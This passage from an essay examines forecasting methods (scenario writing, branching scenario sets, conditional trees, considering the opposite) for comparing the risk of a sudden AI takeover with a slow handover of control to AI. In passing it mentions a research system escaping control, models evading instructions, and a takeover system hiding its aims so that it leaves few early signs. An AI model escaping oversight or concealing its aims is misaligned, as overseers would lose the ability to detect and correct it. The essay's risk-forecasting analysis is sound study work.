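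People who have spent a month on a scenario may be reluctant to call it improbable, and separating them from the underwriters addresses this problem. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriters to be more sceptical. But underwriters still have to read the scenario, and that may be enough to bias them. The forecasters in Istanbul overrated the invasion of Poland even though they hadn't written the scenario.

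The proposal comes with a mathematical model rather than a test. Suppose the underwriters think a kind of catastrophe happens $f$ times a year on average and costs $c$ each time, and that someone who never reads the stories would have thought of it with probability $q$. On average, that person's estimate of the yearly loss is lower than the underwriters' by

$(1-q)\,f\,c$

If $f$ is 0.01, $c$ is $500 billion and $q$ is 0.2, the gap is $4 billion a year. The formula uses the underwriters' values for $f$ and $c$, so it measures disagreement with them but can't show that they are right.

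The model has a more basic problem for comparisons with structural risk. It represents losses as a slow drift plus sudden jumps, then deliberately omits the drift. In the earlier example, a handover reduced the value of the future from 100 to 10 by removing 4.5 every year. That loss is all drift, so the method would count it as zero.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that writers may favour dramatic events or ones that resemble what they already know. They argue that even biased speculation is better than none as long as it produces new scenarios. But such speculation could improve the estimate of each risk and still distort the comparison between them. Suppose takeover and structural catastrophe each have a 5% chance, and an analyst who has thought of no route to either puts both at zero. If the writers then find routes that account for 4 percentage points of the takeover risk and 1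 point of the structural risk, both estimates get closer to the truth, but takeover now looks four times as likely as structural catastrophe. For a fair comparison, an agency would have to commission as many stories about slow catastrophes as about sudden ones, and give the underwriters some way to price a loss that can't be traced to a particular event.

### Sets of branching scenarios

Companies often write several scenarios of the future so that no single one dominates their plans. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried a version of this by having political experts explore many ways Canada might break up (Econlib 2006). Their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% beforehand and an average of 158% afterwards. They also became less accurate, because they raised their estimates for things that didn't happen. Open-minded experts on the subject, who took the odd possibilities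 seriously, were affected most.

Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100%. But this is fair only if the exercise inflated every estimate by the same proportion, and it probably inflated an outcome with six subplots more than "nothing much changes".

Scenario sets don't always have this effect. Paul Schoemaker, who ran experiments on them in the 1990s, suggested that they use one bias to counter another. A coherent story makes an unlikely future seem more likely, which helps people who are too sure of a single forecast. By that reasoning, someone who gives the handover 0.1% without having thought about it may benefit from reading several versions of it, while someone who already gives it 20% may end up with an estimate that is too high.

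*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports field experiments at American transport agencies, where experts judged which roads, railways and ports to build for the next thirty years. Each expert first studied one of three or four futures. Experts became more favourable to an investment if it was useful in the future they had studied, and less favourable if it wasn't. Later they discussed all the futures together. In a study at a seaport, about 70% of the judgements had changed by the end, but average confidence barely changed, from 0.811 to 0.814.

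There was no control group, so some of those changes might have happened anyway. Still, the result gives forecasters a reason to read both AI stories before estimating either risk, and to have half of any group read the handover story first.

The best evidence on accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament with real outcomes. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned some forecasters to about 45 minutes of scenario training. It taught them to imagine more futures, draw decision trees and check that the probabilities of competing outcomes added up to no more than 100%. The trained forecasters were more accurate than those with no training. Perhaps the rule about totals kept them from making the same error as the experts on Canada, although the two exercises differed in many other ways.

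Training in probability, which taught people to look up how often similar things had happened and to average several estimates, did better still. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training against common biases improved accuracy by 6 to 11% in forecasting tournaments over four years.

The questions in Mellers and colleagues' tournament stayed open for an average of 102 days, and many had close precedents. Nobody can look up how often civilisations lose control to AI, so the most effective training is the hardest to apply here. It may help more with estimating single steps, such as whether rival states would keep to a limit on a weapon, because forecasters can check how often states have done so before.

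### Questions that would change the forecast

Conditional trees start from an outcome and work back to earlier events. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people, mostly experts on AI and its risks, to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The interviewees then named earlier events that would change their estimate and said by how much. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions, such as whether a given event happens by 2030.

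A forecaster learns little from a question whose answer is nearly certain in advance. Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10% chance. A dramatic event with a 2% chance of happening would raise this to 50%, and its absence would lower it to about 9.2%. A less dramatic event with a 40% chance would raise it to 16%, and its absence would lower it to 6%. Learning whether the dramatic event happened would change the forecast by about 1.6 percentage points on average, compared with 4.8 points for the less dramatic one. McCaslin and colleagues used a different formula for the same purpose. Ranking questions this way helps in comparing the two AI risks, because a question about purchasing rules can rank above one about a robot army.

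The survey also checked for contradictions. If $C$ is the earlier event and $U$ is extinction, then

$P(U)\ge P(U\mid C)\,P(C)$

Estimates of 1% for extinction, 20% for the event, and 10% for extinction if the event happens contradict each other, because extinction through the event alone would have a 2% chance. The survey asked people who gave such estimates to revise them.

Eight superforecasters, all of whom thought extinction very unlikely, rated a selection of the questions. On average, the questions about 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The most informative 2030 question, both for the superforecasters and for a separate group of worried experts, was whether AI systems in some country will freeze people's assets, stop them voting or restrict their movement on a large scale. The superforecasters thought such an event would make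 extinction about 13 times as likely, and the experts about twice as likely.

This event resembles the handover story more than a sudden takeover. But one enthusiastic respondent raised its score a lot, and knowing whether it happens would remove only about 3.6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty.

Another question asked about AI systems that make purchases autonomously, the first step in the handover scenario. The experts ranked it second for 2030, while the superforecasters thought the answer would hardly change their estimate. It was in the survey only because the researchers had picked it at random from questions that did badly in a quick first round. They may have discarded other good signs of structural risk in that round, although with four to six experts per question, the ranking could also be luck.

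All of these scores measure how much people expect to change their minds. Nobody can know whether they will, or whether that will make them more accurate, until the events happen or fail to happen. The outcome used was extinction, and nobody has yet built a tree for a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes Peter Scoblic and Tetlock's proposal to combine trees with scenario sets. Planners would write several futures and then find clusters of near-term questions whose answers show which one is emerging. For the two AI stories, both clusters should have the same deadlines, and each should include events that would count against its story. The takeover cluster may still be less informative, because a system that hides its aims gives few early signs.

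### Considering the opposite

A much easier method is to ask people why they might be wrong. In *Considering the opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston tested this in two experiments, one on how people interpret new evidence about social issues and one on how they check their impressions of someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than telling them to be fair did.

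The opposite of both an AI takeover and a handover is a world in which people keep control. A forecaster who has just put takeover at 8% could easily consider a handover as the opposite, but that only moves attention from one catastrophe to another. The forecaster should instead write down why the research system might fail to escape, and why the ministries might keep enough staff to take their work back. A few good reasons are enough, since requiring many can backfire.

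People can also write down an opposite scenario and then ignore it. In experiments where people predicted how long their own tasks would take, imagining a pessimistic outcome didn't change their predictions, even when the outcome was plausible. They did take such outcomes into account when predicting someone else's completion time, so they seem to have had a motive for ignoring them in their own case. A researcher who works on takeover and one who works on institutions might therefore do better to argue against each other's estimates than against their own, though nobody seems to have tried this with AI risk.

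### When equal treatment misleads

In a 600-word story, a writer can give 200 words to each week of a three-week takeover, but only 30 to each year of a twenty-year handover. To make the handover as detailed, the writer has to choose a few scenes and a central character, perhaps a minister who can't overrule the software. Readers may then blame the minister, or think the danger is limited to that ministry, when the risk consists of thousands of decisions by people who never meet. Removing detail from the takeover could also make the stories equal, but then readers may miss how the takeover is supposed to work. It is safer to write a plain and a detailed version of each story and report all four estimates.

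Making the two stories equally long can also hide a difference in evidence. If researchers know more about how models evade instructions than about how ministries lose skills, or the reverse, the better-supported risk deserves a longer discussion. The evidence for each risk belongs in a separate document with no length limit, which forecasters can read after recording their reactions to the stories.

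Extra lists have drawbacks. Extending a fault tree reminds people of causes they had overlooked, but people also assign some probability to each new branch just because it is listed. If the same person writes all the lists, they may share that person's blind spots, so agreement between them would be weak evidence.

No one can score these methods against the catastrophes themselves either, so the nearest substitute is a record of forecasts about slow political change. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored long-range forecasts on subjects such as national borders. They found that accuracy fell faster as the time range lengthened on topics where experts had no advantage even at shorter range. Permanent loss of control may well be such a topic, and unlike a border, it gives forecasters no clear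 result to learn from.
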